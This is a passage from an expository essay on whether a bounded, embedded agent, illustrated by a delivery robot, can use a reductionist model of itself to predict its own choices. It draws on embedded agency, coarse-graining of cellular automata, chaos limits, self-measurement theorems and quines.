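# Whether a bounded agent can trust a reductionist model of itself

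## What is a reductionist self-model, and what would it mean to trust it?

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a person, a chess program or a robot. A self-model is the part of an agent's picture of the world that represents the agent itself. It can be crude and need not mention physics, as with "I never get any reading done on trains". A reductionist self-model describes the agent as small parts obeying general laws, and leaves the agent's beliefs and choices to be derived from what the parts do. Any agent with a physical body has good reason to think that some such description is true of it, since nobody has found matter in brains or processors that breaks the laws other matter obeys. It is less clear whether the agent can use the description, because real agents are bounded, which means they have limited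 memory and computing time, and working out the behaviour of trillions of parts takes a great deal of both. The problem belongs mainly to agent foundations, the study of what belief and choice amount to for agents that are part of the physical world, though much of the relevant work comes from physics, logic and the theory of computation.

Suppose a robot delivers parcels around a large building. Its memory holds the design of its own computer down to the transistors, the program that the computer runs, and a correct account of the physics of transistors, batteries and motors. At noon tomorrow it will decide whether to start the afternoon's deliveries or go to the charger, and a customer wants to know tonight which it will do. The decision will be a physical event in a machine whose workings the robot knows. But the circuit diagram has no entry for that decision, so the robot has to work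 it out itself from what it knows about its hardware, its program and the physics.

### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

Most theory of rational choice describes a less limited agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He may be unsure which game it is, but he always knows how a given game would respond to given button presses. He doesn't have to think about himself, because he isn't part of the game, and for his purposes he might as well be indivisible. Alexei is a dualistic agent, meaning that he stands outside his environment and exchanges only observations and actions with it.

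Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence, which makes her an embedded agent. She has no clean input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. The robot is in the same position. Heat from a boiler room can corrupt its memory without passing through any sensor, and the memory that would have to store a model of the building is itself in the building.

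The mathematical ideal behind Alexei is AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI treats every program that could be generating its observations as a hypothesis about its environment, and chooses its action at step *k* by the rule

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \ldots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \ldots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

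The last sum runs over every program *q* that, on a universal computer *U*, outputs the observations *o* and rewards *r* when given the actions *a*. A program of length ℓ(*q*) bits gets weight 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>, the probability of producing it by flipping a fair coin for each bit. This weighting is the Solomonoff prior. The rest of the formula picks the action with the highest expected total reward up to the final step *m*. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the weights to Epicurus's maxim to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence and Ockham's maxim to prefer simple ones. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, still take Universal AI, the theory built around AIXI, as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence.

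AIXI considers only computable worlds, but it is itself uncomputable. To apply its rule, an agent would have to know what every program outputs, including programs that run forever without producing output, and no computer can determine that in general. So none of the worlds that AIXI can fully represent could contain it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" for the related reason that it takes its own policy to be fixed, whatever happens in the environment. A robot built on that assumption could learn a lot about screwdrivers, but it would have no hypothesis in which a screwdriver in its memory board changes how it chooses.

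For an embedded agent, the inequality is reversed. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh et al., 2025) models such an agent as a computation running inside a larger computation, and shows that the environment always has more capacity than any agent within it. Its example environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Life can simulate any computer, so it can simulate an agent, which then occupies a finite patch of the grid. That agent could write down the complete physics of its world in a couple of sentences, but working out what follows from them takes much more computation. A cell's colour one step ahead depends on a block of 9 cells, two steps ahead on 25, and a thousand steps ahead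 on about four million.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) replaces AIXI's hypotheses about environments with hypotheses about "universes" that also contain the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions along with its observations. This removes AIXI's separation between agent and world, but the ideal version of the agent still has unlimited computing power. The robot is part of its world and has limited computing power.

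### Three claims that share the name "reductionism"

Reductionists may be making any of three claims, and the robot's difficulty arises from the differences between them. The first is that everything consists of small parts obeying general laws. The second, which philosophers call supervenience, is that the facts about the parts fix all the other facts. On this view, two worlds that match particle for particle cannot differ in anything else, so the robot in one could not be planning to recharge while its twin in the other plans to deliver. The third is that someone who knows the facts about the parts can work out the higher-level facts from them.

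The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) classes composition and supervenience as "ontological" reduction, which most philosophers and biologists now take for granted. It classes derivation as "epistemic" reduction, the most disputed kind. According to the entry, one kind of reduction does not straightforwardly entail another. The physicist Philip Anderson made a similar complaint about his colleagues in *More Is Different* (1972). He granted that everything reduces to simple fundamental laws but denied that this implies an ability to start from those laws "and reconstruct the universe". He called the belief in that ability the "constructionist" hypothesis. The philosopher Morrison notes that Anderson thought scientists accept the reduction to fundamental laws without question.

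A little notation shows where the gap lies. Write *x* for the microstate tonight, the full detailed state of the robot and of everything that can affect it before noon. Write *T* for the physical law that carries one microstate to the next. Supervenience then amounts to the existence of a function *h* that assigns to every microstate the higher-level facts that go with it, such as "the robot has decided to recharge". If noon is *n* steps away, tomorrow's decision is

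$$h(T^n(x)).$$

(If the laws involve chance, the expression gives probabilities instead.) Composition and supervenience guarantee that this expression has a value, but not that the robot can find it by tonight. The robot may fail because *n* is enormous, since a processor running at a billion cycles a second goes through about 86 trillion of them in a day. It may also fail because *h* is hard to compute even from the right microstate. jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argues that minds running in encrypted form would be an example of the second problem, because the physical facts would determine the mental facts but no one could efficiently extract the mental facts from them.

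The robot's choice can therefore be derivable from its parts in a generous sense or a strict one. In the generous sense, anyone with unlimited time and a dictionary that translates voltages into decisions could derive the choice by brute-force simulation. In the strict sense, the choice is derivable only if this robot can derive it on its own processor before the customer hangs up.

Much of the popular case for reductionism uses the generous version, and it is persuasive on those terms. In *Reductionism*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a former naval gunner who insisted that relativity gives the wrong answer for artillery shells because Newtonian mechanics governs objects at that speed. Yudkowsky replied that relativity is always the more accurate of the two, and that the gunner might at most lack the time to compute with it. The essay applies the same reasoning to models of a Boeing 747. A computer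 model of its airflow may have no element that represents a quark, and a quark model would have none that represents a wing. According to the essay, the multiple levels exist only in our maps, and the aircraft itself has just the lowest one. The quark model still contains the facts about wings and lift, "implicit, rather than explicit".

The word "implicit" matters for the robot, because it does not yet have the facts that are only implicit in its circuit diagram. This does not refute the essay, whose thesis is about what exists, and Yudkowsky openly acknowledges that the quark model of the 747 would take "a gazillion years" to run. But someone could accept the whole essay and be no closer to knowing what the robot will do at noon.

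Readers of the essay raised two objections that bear more directly on self-models. One was that nobody can run the quark model, so nobody can check that it would beat the aerodynamic one, which seems fair as a point about evidence. Similarly, the robot can test its transistor physics only on a few gates for a few microseconds, and has to extrapolate to a whole day of its own thinking. The other objection was that if higher levels exist only in maps, the mind of a cognitive scientist exists only in the mind of a cognitive scientist, which sounds circular. Many reductionists would avoid the circle by accepting that the higher level exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, the usual view is that whatever reduces to something real is itself real, so if thoughts reduce to brain states then thoughts exist. The robot doesn't need to settle this to make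 predictions, because on either view there will be a fact about whether it rolls towards the charger.

*Embedded World-Models* briefly mentions the case that matters most, in which an agent smaller than its world still has the right model of it. (Demski and Garrabrant wrote both texts at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.) Such an agent might know the true physics and the initial conditions but "only be capable of inferring their consequences very approximately". Standard probability theory cannot describe this agent, because it assumes that a reasoner who believes something also believes everything that follows from it. The robot does not, and its uncertainty about noon is logical uncertainty, which means uncertainty about what follows from things it already believes. Measuring its circuits further would not remove that uncertainty.

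### Three things "trust" can mean

Whether the robot should trust its model depends on what trust means. It might mean believing that the model is a true description, expecting accurate results from whatever predictions the robot is able to compute, or acting on those predictions and expecting no harm from doing so. In practice, one of these kinds of trust can fairly easily be justified without the others.

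Suppose the transistor-level model is true in every detail, and that simulating one second of the robot's computer takes the same computer a thousand seconds. If the robot must decide at noon, sixteen hours from now, the simulation will have covered less than the first minute of tonight by then. The robot must guess the rest, and its guess could be as bad as a coin toss without being evidence against the model. The robot should not carry its well-earned confidence in the physics over to the guess just because the guess started from the physics.

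Now suppose that the robot ignores its circuits and consults a log of what it did at past noons. It infers from the log that it goes to the charger when its charge is below 40 per cent and delivers otherwise. This rule predicts its choice correctly nineteen times in twenty, but it is false as a description of the program, which has no such threshold and weighs a dozen quantities against each other. The gunner's Newtonian trajectories were also false in theory but accurate enough for aiming.

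A self-model can also be safe without being accurate. If the robot predicts "charger" on every doubtful day and promises the customer nothing, it will often be wrong, but its mistakes will lead to a few lost deliveries and no broken promises.

Demski and Garrabrant describe the opposite case, an agent that is confident it almost always takes the left path. It could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and an agent with damaged circuits would do all sorts of other harmful things. If the robot is in this position at a fork in a corridor, its self-model is true, and it correctly predicts every day that it will go left. But when it asks what would happen if it went right, it considers the cases in which it does so, and in nearly all of them it is malfunctioning. It therefore expects going right to be disastrous and goes left. The right-hand corridor may be shorter, but the robot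 never collects the evidence that would correct its mistake. As Demski and Garrabrant remark, an agent that always goes left because of this reasoning has gone wrong, even though all its predictions about its own behaviour were correct.

A prediction can also stop being accurate once someone acts on it. Suppose the robot predicts tonight that it will have enough charge to deliver at noon, which is correct if it tops up overnight as planned. Because of the prediction, it skips the top-up, and at noon the low battery sends it to the charger. In Demski and Garrabrant's more hostile version, someone has to map the final route of a road while the construction crew reads the map and builds the road to disprove it. In both cases the forecast affects the outcome it predicts, which weather forecasts seldom do. Ismael, in *The Open Universe*, treats this as the general condition of agents that model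 a universe they belong to. On her view, any model of the whole includes the modeller, and this self-reference makes the agent's knowledge of its own future unstable.

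## How can physics predict anything without a complete theory or the full initial conditions?

Evaluating the formula for the robot's decision, $h(T^n(x))$, directly requires the exact microstate *x*, the exact law *T* and enough time to apply the law *n* times. Physicists have never had the exact microstate of anything as large as a teacup, and they don't have a final theory. But astronomers publish the times of eclipses decades ahead, and an engineer can work out the pressure in a tyre on a hot day. They can do this because they need only a coarse fact about the system, and a coarse fact often depends very little on most of the microstate or on the deepest laws. This happens for several reasons, each of which can fail in a different way.

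### Averages and conserved totals

A litre of air at room temperature and ordinary pressure contains about 2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> molecules. Each molecule's position and velocity take six numbers to specify, and storing them all at eight bytes per number would take more than a trillion terabytes. The list would also be useless almost immediately. *Prediction* (2010) points out that each of the roughly 10<sup>25</sup> molecules in an office follows a chaotic path that becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Yet anyone who knows the volume, temperature and amount of gas can calculate the pressure.

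This works because pressure is the sum of a huge number of small pushes from molecules hitting the walls. When *N* independent contributions add up, the total grows in proportion to *N*, but its typical deviation from the expected value grows only as √*N*, because most of the highs and lows cancel. The relative size of the fluctuation is therefore about

$$\frac{\sqrt{N}}{N} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2.5\times10^{22}}} \approx 6\times10^{-12}.$$

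The number of molecules in a litre of space in the middle of a room fluctuates by about 160 billion. That is six parts in a trillion, too small a change for any ordinary instrument to detect.

Averaging doesn't help predict what one particular molecule will do. It also requires the contributions to be roughly independent. If every pair of contributions has a correlation of ρ, the relative fluctuation stops shrinking at about √ρ, however many contributions there are. With a correlation of 0.01, it never falls below about 10 per cent. The proportion of ten thousand people who take each of two exits is predictable if they choose independently, but not if they all follow the first person to move.

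Conservation laws help in a different way. Collisions pass energy from one molecule to another without creating or destroying any, so a sealed and perfectly insulated bottle of air will contain the same total energy tomorrow as today, whatever paths the molecules take. Collisions scramble most other details of the microstate within about a billionth of a second. A conserved quantity can change in a region only by flowing across the region's edge, which is much slower, so it can still be measured after those details are lost. Metkar, Sah and Zhou (2026), in *Cellular Automata*, survey how local conservation leads from microscopic currents to large-scale transport laws.

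The robot can reason this way about its battery. If the charge is 10 per cent tonight and nobody plugs the robot in, it can predict that it will not be able to complete a two-hour delivery round at noon, without knowing what its program will do in the meantime. But conservation laws usually only rule things out. With a full battery, the robot might or might not complete the round.

### Effective theories

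The gas calculation left out most of known physics, including everything about the insides of atoms. Physicists call a theory "effective" if it covers a limited range of sizes or energies and represents everything outside that range by a few measured constants. *Effective Field Theory for Spontaneously Broken Symmetry* (2024) gives some examples. Newton's theory describes the solar system accurately while treating planets as points. Quantum mechanics represents an atomic nucleus by only its mass and electric charge. The quantum behaviour of molecules affects large-scale thermodynamics only through constants such as the specific heat.

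Such theories work best when the relevant scales are far apart. A nucleus is tens of thousands of times smaller than its atom, so its internal structure hardly affects the electrons. Renormalization is a systematic way to exploit such a gap. Carroll (2021) explains the physicist Kenneth Wilson's version in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*. The theorist picks a cutoff, an energy above which the theory doesn't describe what happens. High energies correspond to short distances, so averaging over everything above the cutoff leaves a theory of long-distance behaviour, whose constants include the average effect of what was left out. If the theorist moves the cutoff, the constants change to compensate, and the predictions about long distances stay the same. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) notes that this process typically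 reduces many different microscopic theories to the same coarse model.

*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) measured this collapse in a simple model of diffusion. Particles sit on a line of sites, and at each time step each one stays put or hops up to three sites to the left or right, with an adjustable probability for each of the seven options. After one step, the distribution of particles reveals all seven probabilities separately. After several steps, it depends almost entirely on a few combinations of them, such as the average drift and the rate of spreading. The other combinations still affect the distribution, but detecting their effect takes exponentially more observations.

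If all seven options are equally likely, the average squared hop is (9 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 9)/7 = 4. A second kind of particle never hops exactly two sites and chooses equally among the other five options. Its average squared hop is (9 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 9)/5, which is also 4. Anyone watching individual hops could soon tell the two kinds apart, but after 100 steps both have spread into nearly the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(4 × 100) = 20 sites. As Machta and colleagues put it, the bond angle of a water molecule can't be inferred from a diffusion measurement and isn't needed to understand how things diffuse in water.

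The collapse to a few parameter combinations happens only when the observations are much coarser than the microscopic scale. Machta and colleagues warn that many sciences lack a clear gap between the two, so physicists' methods for deriving the simpler theory can't be used there. But they found that models from other fields, including a model of signalling inside cells, also depend on a few combinations of their many parameters. Prediction in those fields may therefore need only a few numbers, even though nobody can derive which ones from the microscopic details.

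Carroll makes the stronger claim that a modern effective theory specifies where it applies. Newton's law of gravity did not indicate where it would break down, so astronomers had to find out from observations such as the orbit of Mercury. Quantum field theory does specify the range of energies in which a given model should hold, provided that quantum mechanics, relativity and locality are at least very nearly correct. The model that physicists currently use for particles and weak gravity has passed its tests at all the energies that matter in everyday life. Carroll concludes that the laws underlying everyday life are completely known, because any undiscovered particle must be too heavy, too rare or too weakly interacting to make a difference. Carroll acknowledges that this is not a proof, but it seems strong enough for the robot's purposes. A breakthrough in quantum gravity would be very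 unlikely to change what anyone should expect of a parcel robot at noon. But Carroll calls it "ludicrous" to suppose that the correct theory of higher levels is understood too.

### Destinations that do not depend on the start

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, and he doesn't need to know where in the city they are starting, but he can confidently predict that they will arrive at the airport. To do this, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, drives competently and knows the city. Yudkowsky finds it remarkable that a forecaster can be sure where a process will end without knowing its next step.

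One reader replied that this isn't strange, because all control systems work this way. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees, anyone can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but nobody can say when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The reader seems to be right about the mechanism. Feedback cancels disturbances that a forecaster would otherwise have to know about in advance. If a road is closed, for example, the driver takes a detour and still gets to the airport.

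Suppose a heating and cooling system halves the gap between the actual temperature and the target every 20 minutes. If two identical rooms start at 5 and 30 degrees, the 25-degree difference between them halves ten times in 200 minutes, to about 0.02 degrees, so their starting temperatures hardly matter by then. A state or pattern of behaviour that a system approaches from many different starting points is called an attractor. Attractors don't require a goal or a sensor. A marble released anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom because friction uses up its energy.

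Another reader offered pinball as a comparison. The ball's path is very hard to calculate, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole, and no one attributes that to intelligence. The comparison is only partly fair, because a forecaster can work out where the ball will finish from the odds at each bumper alone, but has to know where the driver is trying to go to predict the driver. That high-level fact replaces an enormous amount of detail, though a particle-by-particle description of the driver would contain it only implicitly.

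Feedback also has a limited range. A thermostat can't keep a room at 20 degrees if the heater is too weak for the coldest nights. And feedback makes only the controlled quantity predictable, so someone who is sure of the room's temperature may still have no idea what the heating will cost.

### When a summary has its own rule

In all of these examples, someone replaces a detailed state with a summary and predicts the later summary directly. This is coarse-graining, and there is an exact condition for when it works. Let π be the operation that turns a detailed state into its summary, *T* the detailed law and *S* a proposed high-level rule. The condition is that

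$$\pi(T(x)) = S(\pi(x)) \quad \text{for every detailed state } x.$$

Summarising the detailed state and then applying the high-level rule must give the same result as applying the detailed law and then summarising. So two detailed states with the same summary must always lead to the same summaries later.

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses computer programs as its model of a high level that runs by its own rules. When a computer executes the command c = a + b, the new value of c depends on the values of a and b and not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors. Engineers design the hardware to make this true. A circuit treats any voltage within a wide band as a 1, and each logic gate pushes the voltage back towards the middle of the band, so small disturbances die out before they can flip a bit. The robot's program is therefore a deliberate coarse-graining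 of its hardware, though whether the robot's choices have an equally good summary is a separate question.

Cellular automata simpler than the Game of Life illustrate the condition. Their black and white cells form a single row, and each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Under rule 128, a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld summarise this automaton by grouping the cells into pairs. They count a pair as black only if both cells are black, and they let one high-level step stand for two detailed steps.

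We can check this with six neighbouring cells, numbered 1 to 6, where cells 3 and 4 are the middle pair. After two steps, cell 3 is black only if cells 1 to 5 were all black at the start, and cell 4 is black only if cells 2 to 6 were. Both are black only if all six cells, and therefore all three pairs, were black. So the high-level rule is rule 128 again, applied to pairs. It involves half as many cells and half as many steps, and it always predicts the pairs correctly.

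A different summary of the same automaton fails. Suppose a pair counts as black if at least one of its cells is black. The starting patterns BBBBBB and BWBWBW (B for black, W for white) then have the same summary, three black pairs. Two steps later the middle pair is black in the first case and white in the second, so no rule that uses only the summary can predict both correctly.

Most coarse-grainings outside mathematics satisfy the condition only approximately, and *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) accordingly allows for both strict and approximate versions of it. Suppose that the high-level rule introduces an error of at most ε at each step, and multiplies any error already present by at most *L*. After *n* steps the total error is at most

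$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \ldots + L^{n-1}).$$

Suppose ε is 0.1 per cent. If *L* is ½, as it might be in a system with strong feedback, the error never exceeds 0.2 per cent. If *L* is 1, it could reach 10 per cent after a hundred steps. If *L* is 2, the bound passes 100 per cent at the tenth step, and the forecast may be worthless. The misfit between the levels is the same in all three cases, so a forecaster who knows only that a summary is "nearly right" can't tell how long it will stay useful.

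An approximate summary can be better than an exact one. In *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, Weeks, Polack and Stepney dropped the requirement that a coarse-grained rule be correct for every possible starting row. Rule 186 produces diagonal stripes that persist and triangles that soon disappear. Its exact coarse-graining into pairs of cells, rule 128, captures only the triangles. They found an approximate one, rule 170, which is sometimes wrong but captures the stripes.

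### Coarse-graining automata that have no shortcut

Rule 128 is easy to predict in full detail, so it doesn't show whether a summary can help when the details are intractable. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its state after a million steps with much less work than going through them all. He suggested that such processes are common in nature and that this is why complex systems are so hard to model. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld reply that he assumes we need infinite precision, when coarse information is usually enough.

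Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this idea on all the automata of the simple kind described above. Three neighbouring cells can have eight colour patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 rules. For each rule, they divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and worked out how a block changes over *N* steps by running the rule on every possible pattern of 3*N* cells. Then they looked for a summary of the blocks that satisfied the condition exactly. One search tried every way of labelling the block patterns black or white, except giving them all the same label, which for blocks of four cells means 65,534 possibilities. Another began by treating just two block patterns as equivalent and merged further patterns only when the condition required it.

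They found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules, including rule 146, which produces a pattern that looks random. If a block of three cells counts as black only when all three are black, the blocks follow rule 128, and it becomes easy to predict what happens to the larger black regions. The discarded details still matter at the level of individual cells, where changing a few in the starting row can produce differences that spread without limit. But if the change leaves the initial summary the same, every later summary stays the same too. In other coarse-grainings, the discarded details make no lasting difference even at the lower level.

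Rule 110 is a harder test. It is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row, so some questions about its long-term behaviour have no general method of solution. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that it can be coarse-grained to rule 0, under which every cell turns white after one step. The resulting prediction is always correct but uninformative, because the coarse-graining registers only the pattern white-black-white-black-white, which rule 110 never produces.

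Israeli and Goldenfeld had more success with a universal automaton that has 14 colours instead of two. The construction leaves parts of its rule table blank, and they filled these in so that the cell keeps its colour. They then found a four-colour summary that tracks three kinds of persistent structure and leaves out the more complicated activity. This shows that a system can be unpredictable in general and still have features that are easy to predict and not entirely trivial.

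The figure of 240 is less impressive than it sounds because it includes coarse-grainings like the one from rule 110 to rule 0. Weeks and colleagues point out that many rules can be reduced to rule 0 or to its all-black counterpart, and that these reductions carry no information about the underlying behaviour. In general, a successful coarse-graining shows that some question about the automaton has an easy answer, but the question may not interest anyone.

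Finding the summary can also take a lot of computation. For blocks of seven cells there are about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> ways to label the blocks black or white, and trying one every millisecond would take about 10<sup>28</sup> years. Song and Grochow's *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020) describes a search that abandons unpromising labellings early, which covered all block sizes up to seven on an ordinary laptop. The search found 56 new coarse-grainings from one elementary rule to another, but none for the 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld had failed to coarse-grain, so those cases were left open. Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture that those rules need larger blocks, because the rule for a large block is highly structured, in the sense that a short program can generate it, and in their experiments highly structured rules nearly always had some valid summary.

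### How far ahead chaos allows

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially until they are no longer small. If an initial error δ<sub>0</sub> grows as δ<sub>0</sub>e<sup>λ*t*</sup>, it reaches the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate, Δ, at about

$$t \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

Because of the logarithm, better measurements extend the horizon very slowly. Suppose errors double every two days. Making the initial measurement a thousand times more accurate adds about ten doublings, or 20 days, and making it a million times more accurate adds about 40 days. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) stresses that greater intelligence doesn't remove this limit. For example, no player, human or artificial, could plan a pinball's path through more than a few bounces.

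Weather is the most thoroughly studied example. Errors grow fastest in the smallest eddies and then spread to larger ones, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before, which is worse than the formula suggests. Since the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's work in 1969, the conventional limit for day-by-day forecasts has been about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) casts some doubt on that figure. Researchers used a machine-learning weather model to adjust the starting conditions for past dates, and found that from the adjusted conditions the model could follow the weather for at least 33 days. The adjustment relies on knowing what the weather did next, so it can't be used to forecast next month. The same starting conditions also helped less in a second model, so some of the improvement came from compensating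 for the first model's faults. Still, the result suggests that the atmosphere may be predictable for longer than two weeks if the starting conditions are good enough.

Discarding detail can also let a model predict further ahead. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on historical weather data with a resolution of about 100 kilometres. Its forecasts remained skilful for 9.1 days, meaning that the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal stayed above 0.6 for that long. To find out why such models work well without data on small eddies, the researchers turned to Lorenz 96, a simplified mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at longer intervals, made errors in those variables about one-seventh as large as networks trained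 on complete data. Those errors also grew about eight times more slowly than in Lorenz 96 itself. The researchers conclude that these networks learn the average effect of the fast variables without reproducing their instability.

They saw the same pattern in Pangu-Weather, an existing AI forecasting system. The version that advances 24 hours at a time was skilful for 9.3 days, and the version that advances one hour at a time for only 2.0 days. Part of that difference could be because the hourly version runs 24 times as often and adds a new error each time, so the Lorenz 96 result is probably the better evidence.

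The coarse models give up some resemblance to the atmosphere to gain accuracy. Tiny disturbances don't grow in them as they would in real weather, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues raise the possibility that the missing physics is part of why AI models struggle with unprecedented extremes. They suggest that modellers might be able to restore some of the lost detail statistically, as random noise and as a dependence on earlier states. For now, these models are like the robot's rule about going to the charger below 40 per cent, which predicts well but describes the underlying process poorly.

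Some features of the weather can be predicted well beyond the limit of detailed forecasts. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January, because the seasons depend on sunlight rather than on the eddies in today's atmosphere.

### What a final theory would add

A better theory wouldn't necessarily achieve what better measurements can't. In *Theories of Everything and Hawking's Wave Function of the Universe*, Hartle (2002) asks what people would know if they had both the complete fundamental laws and the initial condition of the universe, and answers "Not all that much". For example, gravity gives a falling cat, cannonball and economics textbook the same acceleration. This law is among the most accurately tested in physics, but we learn very little about cats, cannonballs or economics from it.

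Quantum mechanics is part of the explanation. A final theory would give a probability for every possible event, but Hartle expects it to predict only a few things with near certainty, such as the approximate smoothness of the universe on large scales. For most events the probabilities would be too even to be useful. The theory would probably give a 50 per cent chance that the London stock market will rise tomorrow, and Hartle suspects that calculating even that is far beyond anyone's present ability.

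Hartle also argues that the theory would be too short to predict everything. A fairly coarse description of the visible universe at a single moment would fill about 10<sup>81</sup> compact discs, while the fundamental laws, together with the textbooks needed to understand them, would fit on one. The regularities that the laws alone don't predict come from what the physicist Murray Gell-Mann calls "frozen accidents", chance events that had lasting consequences. Cats behave alike because they have common ancestors and grow up in similar environments, and the fundamental laws did not determine what those ancestors would be like.

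One objection is that a short rule can produce a great deal of detail. Rule 110 takes only eight bits to write down, and its patterns can be as complicated as any computation. Hartle accepts that every leaf and every thought might follow from a very short program, but sees no evidence that they do. Even if they did, someone would have to run the program, and if there were no shortcut, the prediction might well come after the event. So the objection makes it less certain that the final theory leaves the details open, but doesn't make the theory much more useful for prediction.

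Hartle says that psychology and biology reduce to physics in the sense that everything they study obeys the fundamental laws, but not in the sense that those laws predict the regularities psychologists and biologists care about. The robot also obeys the fundamental laws, but when it recharges depends on its engineers' decisions and the layout of one building, which no final theory would predict. However, the robot has a record of its own design and the physics of its transistors, so ignorance of the accidents that produced it is not the main thing preventing it from working out what it will do at noon.

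## Can an agent hold an exact model of itself and run it ahead of time?

The robot has a correct description of its hardware, its program and the physics behind both, so it could try to answer the customer by building a complete model of itself, running the model forward to noon and looking at the result. This could fail because the model doesn't fit in the robot's memory, because the simulation takes too long to reach noon, or because knowing the result changes what the robot does.

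### Fitting the record inside the agent

Suppose an agent consists of only ten bits of memory. It can be in 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 different states. If it sets aside four bits to record which state it is in, the record has only 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 possible values. Each value covers 64 states on average, and the agent can't tell from the record which of those states it is in. With a nine-bit record, each of the 512 values still covers two states on average. A ten-bit record would take up the whole memory and leave nothing to read it or act on it.

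The agent could still hold a complete record of its own state if five of its ten bits always copied the other five. Only 32 of the 1,024 states would then occur, so five bits would be enough to identify each of them. But the record would take up half the agent's memory, and the counting argument would apply again as soon as any bit outside the record could vary independently of it.

In *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995), the physicist Thomas Breuer proved the much more general result that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds for classical and quantum systems, whether their laws are deterministic or involve chance. *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements* (2012) states the theorem in a way that makes the reason clearer. Whatever an observer has learned must be present in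 the observer's own state, which is only part of the state of the whole. If two states of the whole agree on that part, the observer can't distinguish them. For the ten-bit agent, that part is its four-bit record. A technician with a larger computer could copy out all ten bits, because the technician is outside the system.

An infinite memory would escape the counting argument, since half of it has as many possible contents as the whole. Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, reaches a similar conclusion using a diagonal argument instead of counting. An observer registers a test result by ending up in a "yes" or "no" state, so the result is itself a fact about the observer. Roughly, the argument considers the property that a state has if an observer in that state would get "no" when testing itself. An observer that could test reliably for this property would have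 to get "yes" on itself exactly when it got "no", which is impossible.

Reading a state can also change it. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, points out that classical physics allows an observer to make this disturbance arbitrarily small, for instance by coupling a very light measuring pendulum to a very heavy one. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum, because every measurement exchanges at least one quantum of action. That minimum is probably much too small to matter to a robot reading its own memory. But the robot also has to write down what it reads, which overwrites part of the state it was trying to record.

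### A program can contain its own code

It might seem that a program can't contain its own complete text either. The text would have to include a copy of the text, which would have to include another copy, and so on forever. An instruction in ordinary English avoids the regress:

> Write out the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write out the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"

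Following this instruction produces an exact copy of it. The instruction uses one phrase in two ways, once as an instruction to follow and once as text to copy. Programmers call a program that prints its own text this way a quine. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) explain in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that the mathematician John von Neumann used the same design for a machine that builds copies of itself. One component builds whatever a blueprint describes, another copies the blueprint without interpreting it, and a controller operates them in turn. The blueprint doesn't need to describe itself, because the second component copies it directly.

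Kleene's second recursion theorem is the general result. Let *f* be any procedure that takes the text of a program and always produces the text of a program. Then there is a program *e* for which

$$\varphi_e = \varphi_{f(e)},$$

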